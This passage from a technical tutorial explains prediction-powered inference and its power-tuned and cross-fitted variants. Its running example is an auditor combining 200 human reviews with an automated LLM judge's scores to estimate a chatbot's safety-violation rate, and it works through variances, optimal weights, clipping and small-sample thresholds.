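# Power-tuned and semiparametrically efficient prediction-powered inference

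## Human labels, judge scores and the basic correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating a property of a population, in the simplest case an average, from a small set of trusted measurements and a large set of machine predictions. The trusted measurements show how far off the predictions are on average, and the method removes that error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-powered inference* with scientific data in mind, such as protein structures, images of galaxies and satellite maps of the Amazon. A model can supply predictions of such data for almost nothing, while real measurements take field work or laboratory time. People who evaluate language models face the same imbalance. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that human ratings of a model's output are expensive,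 while a second model can rate the same output cheaply, but its ratings can't be taken as the truth.

The original method gives the predictions full weight. Power-tuned versions instead estimate from the data how much weight to give them. Semiparametrically efficient versions aim for the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can reach in large samples without assuming a particular formula for the data. Both later variants build on the original correction, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

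### A safety audit with two judges

An auditor wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers break a safety rule. Human reviewers can determine whether any one answer breaks the rule, but they are slow, so the auditor gets only 200 reviews. An automated judge, typically a language model with a grading prompt, can score thousands of answers overnight.

The human label Y of an answer is 1 if the reviewer finds a violation and 0 if not. The judge score f is also 1 or 0 in this audit, though it could be any number, such as an estimated probability of a violation. The n answers with both a human label and a judge score form the labelled sample, and the N answers with only a judge score form the unlabelled sample. The formulas also use the ratio r = n/N and the labelled fraction π = n/(n + N). The auditor draws both samples at random from the same pool of answers, and everything below depends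 on this.

The target is θ, the average of Y over the whole pool, which for a yes/no label is the violation rate. Human labels count as the truth by definition, so if reviewers make mistakes, θ is the rate at which reviewers would find violations, and improving the judge will not change that.

Let n = 200 and N = 10,000, so that r = 0.02 and π is just under 0.02. Suppose that 20% of answers break the rule, a fact that the auditor does not know. Two judges are on offer:

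- Judge A flags 80% of the violations and 10% of the acceptable answers.
- Judge B flags 50% of the violations and 25% of the acceptable answers.

Over the whole pool, judge A disagrees with the reviewers on 12% of answers (4% are missed violations and 8% are false alarms). Judge B disagrees on 30% (10% and 20%), which is worse than the 20% disagreement that would result from passing every answer. Judge B's output is still informative, because one in three of the answers it flags is a real violation, compared with one in seven of the answers it passes.

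### What makes an estimate good

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample into a guess at an unknown quantity. The obvious one averages the 200 human labels and ignores the judge's scores. This gives the labels-only estimate, which papers usually call "classical". If the reviewers find 43 violations among the 200 answers, the labels-only estimate is 21.5%.

The estimate depends on which 200 answers were sampled. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, the estimator's bias would be the gap between the average of the estimates and θ. The variance would be the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which expresses the spread in percentage points. The labels-only estimate has no bias, because each randomly drawn answer has a θ = 20% chance of being a violation. Its variance is Var(Y)/n.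 For a yes/no label, Var(Y) equals θ(1 − θ), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variance is 0.16/200 = 0.00080 and the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that should contain θ with a stated frequency. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 5.5 points in the audit. Its coverage is the share of repeated audits in which the interval contains θ.

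The 95% coverage relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent items follows a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit of ever more human labels, and it can fail badly at the n the auditor has. For example, with 20 human labels and a true violation rate of 2%, there is a 67% chance that the reviewers find no violation. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which misses the true rate. The coverage of this nominal 95% interval is therefore at most about 33%.

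### Why the judge's average is not enough

Judge scores alone give a precise but biased estimate of θ. Judge A flags 24% of the pool and judge B flags 30%, while the true rate is 20%. The average of judge A's scores over the 10,000 unlabelled answers has a standard error of only 0.4 points, a seventh of the labels-only figure. An interval around that average would typically run from 23.2% to 24.8% and would practically never contain θ. Scoring a million more answers would only narrow the interval around 24%.

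Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, call this the naive estimator and warn that high accuracy on individual items does not make it safe. Judge A is right on 88% of answers, but its average is off by 4 points because its false alarms outnumber its misses. The average would be right if the two kinds of mistake balanced, but the auditor can't check this without human labels. When Angelopoulos, Bates and their co-authors tried the naive approach on their scientific datasets, its interval missed the true value in every case.

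### The correction

PPI keeps the judge's average and uses the labelled sample to measure its error:

PPI estimate = (average of f over the N unlabelled items) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled items)

In one possible outcome of the audit, Judge A flags 2,410 of the 10,000 unlabelled answers, or 24.1%. In the labelled sample it misses 9 of the 43 violations and raises 15 false alarms. Y − f is +1 for each miss, −1 for each false alarm and 0 wherever judge and reviewer agree, so its average is (9 − 15)/200, or −3.0 percentage points. The PPI estimate is 24.1% − 3.0 points = 21.1%.

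The same sum in another order shows better why this might help:

PPI estimate = labels-only estimate + (average of f over the unlabelled items − average of f over the labelled items)

Judge A flagged 49 of the 200 labelled answers, or 24.5%, compared with 24.1% of the much larger unlabelled sample. This suggests that the auditor's 200 answers were, by chance, slightly worse than the pool as a whole, so PPI lowers the human estimate by the difference, from 21.5% to 21.1%. The auditor could apply only part of this adjustment by multiplying it by a weight λ, where λ = 0 ignores the judge and λ = 1 gives PPI. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses λ from the data.

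Song and colleagues identify the PPI mean with the "difference estimator", which survey statisticians have long known. Survey statisticians mostly estimate averages and totals, and they use a few interpretable variables as auxiliary information. The PPI literature extends the idea to other targets, such as regression coefficients, and allows the auxiliary information to come from a black box.

The proof that PPI has no bias takes a few lines. Write E[·] for the average over the whole pool. Over repeated audits:

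- The average of f over the unlabelled items is E[f] in expectation, because the auditor draws those items at random from the pool.
- The average of Y − f over the labelled items is E[Y] − E[f] in expectation, because the auditor draws those items at random from the same pool.
- The sum is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y] = θ.

The judge's average cancels whatever its value, so the result holds however accurate the judge is. It holds for judge A, judge B, a coin flip, and a judge that flags exactly the acceptable answers. The proof does require that the labelled sample be drawn at random and that the judge be fixed before anyone uses that sample. If an engineer had kept rewriting the grading prompt until the judge agreed with those 200 labels, the judge's errors would be smaller on the labelled items than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

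### The variance, and how PPI can lose

Since the labelled and unlabelled samples are separate random draws, the two averages in the PPI estimate vary independently and their variances add:

Var(PPI estimate) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

The 95% interval is again the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with both variances computed from the data. Like the labels-only interval, it has an asymptotic coverage guarantee. The preprint *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proves this guarantee for the mean and gives separate finite-sample intervals in an appendix.

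For judge A, Y − f is +1 on 4% of answers and −1 on 8%. Its mean is −0.04 and its mean square is 0.12, so Var(Y − f) = 0.12 − 0.0016 = 0.1184. The judge flags 24% of answers, so Var(f) = 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The variance of the PPI estimate is 0.1184/200 + 0.1824/10,000 = 0.000592 + 0.000018, or 0.00061. For judge B, Y − f is +1 on 10% of answers and −1 on 20%, so Var(Y − f) = 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, and Var(f) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The PPI variance is 0.00145 + 0.000021, or 0.00147.

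| Estimate | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same variance without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.00080 | 2.8 points | ± 5.5 points | 200 |
| PPI with judge A | 0.00061 | 2.5 points | ± 4.8 points | 262 |
| PPI with judge B | 0.00147 | 3.8 points | ± 7.5 points | 109 |

Using PPI with judge A improves the estimate's precision about as much as 62 extra human labels would. With judge B, PPI makes the estimate less precise, as if the auditor had discarded 91 of the 200 reviews. The estimate with judge B is still unbiased, and its interval still has the right coverage in the limit, but the interval is wider than the one the auditor would get by ignoring the judge.

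The loss comes from the subtraction. For any judge,

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f)

where the covariance Cov(Y, f) measures how far human label and judge score rise and fall together. Subtracting f brings in all of the judge's own variation and takes out twice the part that it shares with the human labels. For judge A the sum is 0.16 + 0.1824 − 0.224, a net reduction. For judge B it is 0.16 + 0.21 − 0.08, and the variance nearly doubles. Song and colleagues put the general condition this way: with few labelled items relative to unlabelled ones, PPI beats the labels-only estimate when Var(f) is smaller than 2 Cov(Y, f).

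For a yes/no judge, Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) equals the violation rate among the answers the judge flags minus the rate among those it passes. With the Var(f)/N term included, PPI improves the estimate only if this gap exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 51 points in the audit. Judge A meets this condition, with violation rates of 67% and 5% and a gap of 61 points. Judge B's rates are 33% and 14%, a gap of 19 points, so PPI makes the estimate worse even though the answers judge B flags are more than twice as likely to be violations as those it passes.

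More scores would not make judge B useful. Even with an infinite unlabelled sample, its variance would be 0.00145, because nearly all of the variance comes from the term divided by n. Even with judge A, which is a good judge, PPI beats the labels-only estimate only once N passes about 880. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PPI brings no improvement when the predictions are too inaccurate or when the unlabelled dataset is too small compared with the labelled one.

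In the paper's own experiments, PPI needed fewer human labels than the labels-only method. The experiment closest to the audit estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms. The researchers had human annotations for more than 1.3 million images. In each of 100 trials, they drew n images at random as the labelled sample and hid the other annotations. To reject the hypothesis that at most 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 labels and the labels-only method needed 449. For a question about protein structure, with predictions from AlphaFold, the figures were 316 and 799. The saving was much smaller for the median expression level of a yeast gene, at 764 against 900. The predictors were strong, however, and none of the six comparisons used anything like judge B.

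When the grading prompt is new and the rule is vague, an auditor may well not know beforehand which of the two judges the prompt will resemble. Discarding judge B would be safe, but it would lose some information about where the violations are. PPI has no setting between giving the judge full weight and ignoring it. The auditor therefore needs to know how much weight to give the judge, and under what assumptions the result will be no worse than using the human labels alone.

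## Tuning the weight given to the judge

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. In PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose λ from the data. They call this power tuning because an estimate with a smaller variance gives a statistical test more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference. For an average such as the violation rate, the best weight can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

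### The weighted estimate

Weighted estimate = labels-only estimate + λ × (average of f over the unlabelled items − average of f over the labelled items)

With judge A, the bracket came to −0.4 points, so a weight of 0.5 would move the estimate from 21.5% to 21.3%.

Both averages in the bracket have expectation E[f], so the bracket has expectation zero, as does any fixed multiple of it. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased at every fixed λ, meaning any λ set without looking at the labelled sample, including values above 1 and below 0. This lets the auditor choose λ purely for its effect on the variance. Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that a λ fitted to a small labelled sample can bias the estimate.

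### The weight with the smallest variance

The variance is easiest to find after sorting the terms by sample:

Weighted estimate = (average of Y − λf over the n labelled items) + λ × (average of f over the N unlabelled items)

As with PPI, the variances of the two parts add. The rest takes four steps.

1. The variance is Var(Y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N.
2. Expanding the first term gives [Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²Var(f)]/n + λ²Var(f)/N.
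3. Since 1/N equals r/n, the two terms in λ² combine, and the variance becomes [Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, f) + λ²(1 + r)Var(f)]/n.
4. This is a parabola in λ that opens upwards. Its slope is zero where 2λ(1 + r)Var(f) = 2Cov(Y, f).

The best weight is therefore

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + r)Var(f))

Step 3 also shows why a small enough weight of the right sign reduces the variance for any judge whose scores are correlated with the human labels. The judge adds variance in proportion to λ² and removes it in proportion to λ, so halving the weight halves the variance removed but cuts the variance added to a quarter. PPI made the estimate worse with judge B because a weight of 1 was far too large for that judge.

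Putting λ* back into the variance gives the smallest value that any λ can reach:

Smallest variance = Var(Y)/n − Cov(Y, f)² / (n(1 + r)Var(f))

The first term is the variance of the labels-only estimate. The second term is the reduction in variance. It contains the square of the covariance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the covariance is zero.

At any other weight λ, the variance exceeds this minimum by (1 + r)Var(f)(λ − λ*)²/n. This excess is symmetric around λ*, so when λ* is positive, every weight between 0 and 2λ* gives a lower variance than the labels-only estimate, and weights above 2λ* give a higher one. PPI uses a weight of 1, so its variance is lower than that of the labels-only estimate exactly when λ* exceeds one half.

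For the two judges in the audit:

- Judge A has a covariance of 0.112 and Var(f) = 0.1824, so λ* = 0.112/(1.02 × 0.1824) = 0.60.
- Judge B has a covariance of 0.04 and Var(f) = 0.21, so λ* = 0.04/(1.02 × 0.21) = 0.19.

| Estimate | λ | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same variance without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 0.00080 | 2.8 points | ± 5.5 points | 200 |
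| PPI with judge A | 1 | 0.00061 | 2.5 points | ± 4.8 points | 262 |
| Best weight with judge A | 0.60 | 0.00046 | 2.2 points | ± 4.2 points | 346 |
| PPI with judge B | 1 | 0.00147 | 3.8 points | ± 7.5 points | 109 |
| Best weight with judge B | 0.19 | 0.00076 | 2.8 points | ± 5.4 points | 210 |

The best weight helps even with judge A, where PPI already worked, and raises the judge's value from 62 extra human labels to 146. With judge B, PPI was equivalent to losing 91 human reviews. The best weight turns that into a gain of about 10, which is small for 10,200 automated scores.

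### What the weight means

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe tuning as interpolation between the labels-only estimate and PPI, which suggests that λ measures how good the judge is. Eyre and Madras prefer to read λ as a regression coefficient. Apart from the factor 1 + r, λ* is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts the human label from the judge score. On this reading, λ converts judge scores into the units of the human labels.

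For a yes/no judge, the slope is the violation rate among flagged answers minus the rate among passed answers. This gap is 61 points for judge A and 19 points for judge B, and dividing each by 1.02 gives that judge's weight. If judge A flags one extra answer in the labelled sample, the auditor should expect about 0.61 extra violations rather than one, and correct the estimate accordingly.

The factor 1 + r accounts for the noise in the unlabelled sample. If the judge were perfect, so that f always equalled Y, the best estimate would be the plain average over all n + N items. The weighted estimate equals that average when λ = N/(n + N), which is 1/(1 + r), or 0.98 in the audit. As the unlabelled sample shrinks, its average becomes less reliable and the best weight falls. With 200 unlabelled answers, PPI with judge A would have a variance of 0.0015, nearly twice the labels-only figure. The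 best weight would fall to 0.31 and reduce the variance to 0.00063. Tuning thus removes the minimum of about 880 unlabelled answers below which PPI with judge A did not help.

### How much a judge can save

The correlation ρ between human label and judge score is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so ρ² = Cov(Y, f)²/(Var(Y)Var(f)). In these terms the smallest variance has a compact form:

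Smallest variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + r))

When N is much larger than n, r is close to zero and the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from using labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this to plan studies. A judge with squared correlation ρ² reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly ρ², so a ρ² of 0.5 roughly halves it.

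Judge A has a ρ of 0.66 and a ρ² of 0.43, while judge B's ρ² is only 0.05. To match the precision of 200 reviews without a judge, the auditor would need about 115 reviews with judge A and 191 with judge B. Because the saving depends on the square of ρ, even a fairly accurate judge saves less than its accuracy suggests. Judge A agrees with the reviewers on 88% of answers, yet the auditor still needs more than half of the reviews.

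Before collecting any labels, an auditor may know a judge's error rates from earlier work but not its covariance with the reviewers. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the covariance from the error rates for a yes/no judge. Let p be the violation rate, s the share of violations that the judge flags and q the share of all answers that it flags. Then Cov(Y, f) = p(s − q) and Var(f) = q(1 − q). For judge A, the covariance is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.24) = 0.112, as above. The auditor has to guess p, which the audit is meant to measure, so it would be sensible to try several values.

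### Estimating the weight from the data

The auditor doesn't know the covariance or the variance in λ*, so PPI++ replaces each with an estimate from the available data, called a plug-in estimate. The algorithm for a mean is as follows.

1. Estimate Cov(Y, f) from the labelled sample, the only place where both values exist.
2. Estimate Var(f) from all n + N judge scores, since this needs no human labels.
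3. Compute the estimated weight λ̂ = (estimated covariance) / ((1 + n/N) × estimated variance).
4. Compute the weighted estimate with λ̂ in place of λ.
5. Compute the standard error as the square root of Var(Y − λ̂f)/n + λ̂²Var(f)/N. The first variance comes from the labelled sample and the second from all n + N scores.
6. For a 95% interval, extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

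The official Python package, ppi_py, differs in step 5, where it computes the spread of the scores from the unlabelled sample alone. With 10,000 unlabelled answers and 200 labelled ones, this makes practically no difference.

In the audit outcome described earlier, judge A flagged 49 of the 200 labelled answers, including 34 of the 43 violations. The estimated covariance is 34/200 − (43/200)(49/200) = 0.117. Across both samples, it flagged 2,459 of 10,200 answers, so the estimated variance of f is 0.241 × 0.759 = 0.183. The estimated weight is 0.117/(1.02 × 0.183) = 0.63, a little above the true optimum of 0.60. The tuned estimate is 21.5% − 0.63 × 0.4 points, or 21.2%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The interval runs from 17.0% to 25.5%, compared with 15.8% to 27.2% for the labels-only interval from the same reviews.

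### What the guarantee covers

If the auditor knew λ* in advance, the variance formula would hold exactly at every sample size, and the tuned estimate would never have a larger variance than the labels-only one. Because the auditor has to estimate λ*, the guarantee is only asymptotic.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that estimating λ* makes no difference in the limit. For a mean, their result requires that both samples are independent random draws from the same population, that the judge is fixed beforehand and its scores vary, and that the human labels and judge scores have finite variances. As n grows and n/N approaches a constant r, the distribution of the estimate with λ̂ approaches a bell curve centred on θ, with the same variance as if the auditor had used λ* itself. That variance is no larger than the labels-only variance, and strictly smaller whenever the judge's scores correlate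 with the human labels. The interval's coverage also approaches its nominal level.

The reason is visible in the difference between the two estimates:

(estimate with λ̂) − (estimate with λ*) = (λ̂ − λ*) × (average of f over the unlabelled items − average of f over the labelled items)

Both factors on the right shrink towards zero as the samples grow. The second shrinks about as fast as the standard error, so the product shrinks faster and eventually becomes negligible. In the worked example, the error in the weight is about 0.03 and the bracket is −0.4 points, so the mistuned weight shifts the estimate by about 0.01 points, far less than the standard error of 2.2.

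Angelopoulos and colleagues write in the PPI++ abstract that their confidence sets "always improve" on intervals from the labelled data alone. Their theorem shows only that the sets are no worse in the limit, with a tie when the covariance is zero. They are more careful in the theory section, where they add the word "asymptotically" to the comparison. The theorem doesn't bound the loss at any particular n, and Eyre and Madras found that PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few labels.

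The theorem also doesn't guarantee that tuning will improve any single audit. In the worked example, the tuned estimate (21.2%) was closer to the true 20% than the labels-only estimate (21.5%), but with another draw of 200 answers, the labels-only estimate could be closer.

### The simulation with known noise

Angelopoulos and colleagues used a simulation to test tuning with finite samples. They drew each true value Y from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and formed the prediction f by adding independent normal noise to Y. They varied the quality of the predictions by setting the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, 1 or 2. They kept N at 10,000, varied n and compared labels-only inference, PPI and tuned PPI over 100 trials per setting. The target coverage was 90% for all intervals.

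The formulas above predict what should happen. Here Cov(Y, f) is 1 and Var(f) is 1 plus the noise variance. For N much larger than n, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | λ* | Interval width with the best weight, relative to labels only | Interval width with PPI, relative to labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 89% | 200% |

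In the simulation, tuned PPI behaved like PPI at the lowest noise level and much like the labels-only method at the highest. At the middle level, where PPI does no better than the human labels alone, tuned PPI clearly beat both. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that tuned PPI is "essentially never worse" than either.

That conclusion rests on average interval widths and coverage. With 100 trials, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so a small shortfall could easily go unnoticed. The simulation also favors the method because its predictions are the true values plus noise, so they always vary more than the true values, and λ* always falls between 0 and 1.

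Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested tuning on real data, including satellite-based predictions and actual observations of deforestation in 1,596 regions of the Amazon. They treated n of the regions as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. Tuned PPI and PPI gave similar intervals when n was small. When n was large, the unlabelled sample was small, and PPI did worse than the labels-only method, while tuned PPI did better than both. This is the effect of the factor 1 + r. On the galaxy images, where the predictions are very accurate and the unlabelled sample is huge, tuning made almost no visible difference.

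### Clipping the weight

λ* can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and it is negative when the judge's scores fall as the human labels rise. This could happen if an engineer set up the judge to output 1 for an acceptable answer, while the human labels use 0. If such a judge were always right, λ* would be −0.98, and the weighted estimate would be as precise as one from 10,200 human reviews.

λ* exceeds 1 when the judge's scores move in the right direction but too timidly. Suppose that judge A reported probabilities instead of verdicts, giving 0.4 to every answer it now flags and 0.1 to every answer it now passes. These scores carry exactly the same information as before, but the distance between them is only 0.3. The best weight grows to 0.60/0.3, or about 2.0, to make up for it. A judge that gives only yes/no verdicts can't cause this problem when the human labels are also yes/no, because the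 gap between two violation rates is never more than 100 points.

Some software clips the weight, replacing a negative λ̂ with 0 and a λ̂ above 1 with 1. Clipping can make some estimates easier to compute, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. These are found by minimizing a function, which may lose the bowl shape that makes its minimum easy to find if the weight is outside the range from 0 to 1. Means don't have this problem, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that they need no clipping. Their package ppi_py still clips the weight for means, in both the point estimate and the interval, unless the user supplies λ.

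With clipping, the estimate's variance is still asymptotically no larger than that of the labels-only estimate. If λ* is negative, the clipped weight converges to 0, which gives the labels-only estimate. If λ* is above 1, the clipped weight converges to 1, which lies between 0 and λ* and so still reduces the variance.

Clipping λ to between 0 and 1 loses some or all of the reduction in variance. If λ* is negative, all of it is lost, so the perfectly reversed judge above would contribute nothing. If λ* is above 1, the lost share is (1 − 1/λ*)². For the timid version of judge A, this share is a quarter, and the variance is 0.00055 instead of 0.00046. An auditor who has to use software that clips λ can avoid the upper limit by multiplying every score by a constant, say 10, which divides λ* by 10 and leaves the unclipped estimate unchanged. If the judge is reversed, multiplying its scores by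 −1 avoids the lower limit.

In an appendix, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared clipped tuning, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, with unclipped tuning. The results overlapped almost completely in every simulation but one. In that simulation, the predictions were −Y plus noise, and the unclipped weight went negative and gave narrower intervals. They concluded that the difference usually doesn't matter, but λ* was always between 0 and 1 in their other mean simulations, so clipping could hardly have made a difference there.

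Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that clipping reduced accuracy more consistently. They compared the clipped estimator in ppi_py with an unclipped one on three of the package's own datasets (forest cover, galaxies and census income), using 500 random splits at each of several labelled sample sizes. The unclipped version had the lower mean squared error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size, and the two had similar coverage. They also ran a simulation in which scores never rose above 0.60, even for items almost certain to be positive. With 16 unlabelled items per labelled one, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.0196 without clipping and 0.0208 with it, about 6% higher. The clipped estimator did little better than PPI in that setting, as one would expect with its weight stuck near 1.

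Van der Laan and van der Laan attribute much of the improvement on the three datasets to removing the limits. That may not explain all of it, because their unclipped estimator also relies more on the labelled sample to estimate Var(f), whereas PPI++ pools all the scores. (Their unclipped method is, to a first approximation, the same as recalibrating the scores with a straight line.) The 30 combinations come from only three datasets, so they are not 30 independent tests.

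Clipping might help even for a mean. Eyre and Madras left the weight unclipped in their own experiments, but they suggest that the limits may help on some data, because a λ̂ estimated from few labels can overshoot badly and clipping pulls it back. This is a reason to limit a noisy estimate, but not a reason to set the limit at 1. For a judge with λ* = 0.19, clipping would leave a λ̂ of 0.9 unchanged, and the resulting estimate would be far worse than one made without the judge.

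## What the tuning costs when labels are few

The auditor can estimate the weight fairly well with 200 reviews, but with 20, λ̂ often lands far from λ*. The PPI++ guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't cover this case. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Free Lunch* that, at a given n, tuning beats the labels-only estimate only if the judge's correlation with the human labels is above a threshold, which rises as labels become fewer.

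### Why fitting the weight adds variance

The tuned estimate uses the labelled sample twice, once for the average of Y and once for the covariance between Y and f. If there are too few labels to estimate the average well, there may also be too few to estimate how closely the judge's scores track the reviewers' labels. A larger unlabelled sample doesn't help estimate the covariance, because it contains no human labels to compare with the scores.

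If the auditor fits λ̂ on one set of labels and uses it on another, the earlier formula for a mistuned weight gives the expected excess over the smallest variance:

Expected excess = (1 + r)Var(f) × (average of (λ̂ − λ*)²) / n

For judge B, λ* is 0.19, and any weight below 0 or above 0.38 makes the estimate worse than the labels-only one. A λ̂ fitted on 10 labels has a standard deviation of 0.32, so an error of one standard deviation in either direction puts it well outside that range. With 100 labels the standard deviation is 0.10, and an error of one standard deviation leaves λ̂ inside the range.

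Mani and colleagues analyze two versions of the method. Single-sample PPI++ is the version described so far, which uses all n labels to fit λ̂ and then uses them again for the estimate. The other version cross-fits λ:

1. Split the labelled sample at random into two halves.
2. Fit λ̂ on the first half and use it to compute the weighted estimate on the second half.
3. Fit λ̂ on the second half and use it to compute the weighted estimate on the first half.
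4. Average the two estimates.

Each λ̂ is then independent of the labels it is applied to, so the cross-fitted estimate is unbiased at any n. The independence also makes an exact variance formula possible.

### The threshold for Gaussian data

The calculation is simplest when Y and f are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let k be the number of human labels used to fit each weight, which is n for the single-sample version and n/2 for the cross-fitted one. With an unlimited unlabelled sample, Mani and colleagues find that

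Variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 + 1/(k − 1)) − ((k − 2)/(k − 1)) × Cov(Y, f)²/(n Var(f))

The first term is the labels-only variance, inflated by the noise in λ̂. The second is the reduction that the judge provides, slightly smaller than it would be with a known λ*. Dividing by the labels-only variance makes the comparison easier:

Variance relative to labels only = 1 + (1 − (k − 2)ρ²)/(k − 1)

This ratio is below 1 exactly when (k − 2)ρ² > 1. The correlation must therefore exceed 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value for the single-sample version and 1/√(n/2 − 2) for the cross-fitted version.

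| Human labels (n) | Correlation needed, single-sample | Correlation needed, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The lay summary of *No Free Lunch* on the conference website rounds the threshold to 1/√n. For Gaussian data, tuning would start to help above 23 labels with judge B's correlation of 0.22, or above 46 with cross-fitting. With judge A's correlation of 0.66, tuning would need only 5 labels, or 10 with cross-fitting.

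The size of the unlabelled sample, N, hardly affects the threshold, because a smaller N shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. N matters only through the estimate of Var(f). For the single-sample version, Mani and colleagues show that n − 2 under the square root becomes n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1) when N is finite. With 20 labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the extra term is 0.015. If there are only 20 unlabelled answers, it is 8, and the required correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.32.

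The single-sample threshold is much older than PPI. People who run computer simulations often reduce the variance of an estimated average by subtracting a multiple of a control variate, a correlated quantity whose true mean they know. They too have to estimate the best multiplier from the same runs. As Mani and colleagues acknowledge, Lavenberg and Welch published a variance-inflation factor for Gaussian control variates in 1981 that implies the same threshold of 1/√(n − 2). Mani and colleagues add the thresholds for cross-fitting and for a finite N, and an exact variance for non-Gaussian data.

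### The exact variance for any distribution

Yes/no labels are far from Gaussian. Mani and colleagues' main theorem covers any distribution with finite fourth moments, which includes all yes/no data. It applies to the cross-fitted estimate with an unlimited unlabelled sample, and its variance is

Labels-only variance − gain + loss + term between folds

- The labels-only variance is Var(Y)/n.
- The gain is Cov(Y, f)²/(n Var(f)), the reduction that the auditor would get by knowing λ*.
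- The loss is the mean squared error of the estimated covariance, divided by n Var(f). This equals the expected excess from a mistuned weight.
- The term between folds is 2T²/(n² Var(f)²), where T is the average of (Y − E[Y])(f − E[f])². It arises because each half of the labelled sample supplies the weight for the other half, so the two estimates are not independent.

The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like the labels-only variance itself. The loss and the term between folds shrink in proportion to 1/n², so they become negligible relative to the gain as n grows. If the mean squared error of the estimated covariance exceeds the squared covariance, the loss is larger than the gain and tuning makes the estimate worse.

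To calculate the loss, the auditor needs the error of a covariance estimated from k = n/2 labels. Write S for the covariance between the squared deviations (Y − E[Y])² and (f − E[f])². Then

Mean squared error of the covariance = S/k + Var(Y)Var(f)/(k − 1) − (k − 2)Cov(Y, f)²/(k(k − 1))

For yes/no data with violation rate θ and a judge that flags a share q of the answers, S = Cov(Y, f)(1 − 2θ)(1 − 2q) and T = Cov(Y, f)(1 − 2q). For judge B, S is 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0096 and T is 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016.

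With n = 20, each weight comes from 10 labels, and the mean squared error of the covariance is 0.00096 + 0.00373 − 0.00014 = 0.00455. This is nearly three times the squared covariance, 0.0016. The four terms are:

- labels-only variance: 0.16/20 = 0.00800
- gain: 0.0016/(20 × 0.21) = 0.00038
- loss: 0.00455/(20 × 0.21) = 0.00108
- term between folds: 2 × 0.016²/(20² × 0.21²) = 0.00003

The variance of the tuned estimate is 0.00873, which is 9% above the labels-only variance. The auditor would do better to ignore judge B.

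With n = 200, the labels-only variance is 0.000800 and the gain is 0.000038. The loss has fallen to 0.000010, and the term between folds is negligible. The total is 0.000772, which is 3.5% below the labels-only variance. Judge B breaks even at about 55 labels, somewhat more than the 46 that the Gaussian rule predicts.

A judge whose scores are independent of the human labels provides no gain. Its covariance is zero, and so are S and T. Only the middle part of the covariance error remains, and the loss is Var(Y)/(n(n/2 − 1)). Adding this to Var(Y)/n multiplies the labels-only variance by

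1 + 2/(n − 2)

The factor is the same for every useless judge, whatever the distribution of its scores. The table compares such a judge with judges A and B when the weights are cross-fitted and the unlabelled sample is unlimited.

| Human labels (n) | Useless judge | Judge B | Judge A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +11.1% | +9.1% | −17.3% |
| 50 | +4.2% | +0.5% | −33.1% |
| 100 | +2.0% | −2.2% | −38.1% |
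| 200 | +1.0% | −3.5% | −40.6% |
| Limit | 0% | −4.8% | −43.0% |

(Change in variance compared with the labels-only estimate.)

These figures contradict the PPI++ abstract's claim of always improving on the labels-only method, but the loss is small at 200 labels. An auditor with 200 reviews risks a 1% increase in variance if the judge is useless, and gains about 40% if it is as good as judge A. The trade-off is much worse at 20 reviews, the kind of sample size at which an auditor most wants a judge's help. Chen and colleagues' planning rule, that a judge saves a fraction ρ² of the labels, omits this loss, so it is too optimistic for small samples.

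### Bias and intervals that are too narrow

Most users of PPI++ don't cross-fit the weight. If they fit λ̂ on the same labels that they then correct, the estimate has a bias, which Mani and colleagues calculate exactly for an unlimited unlabelled sample:

Bias = −T/(n Var(f))

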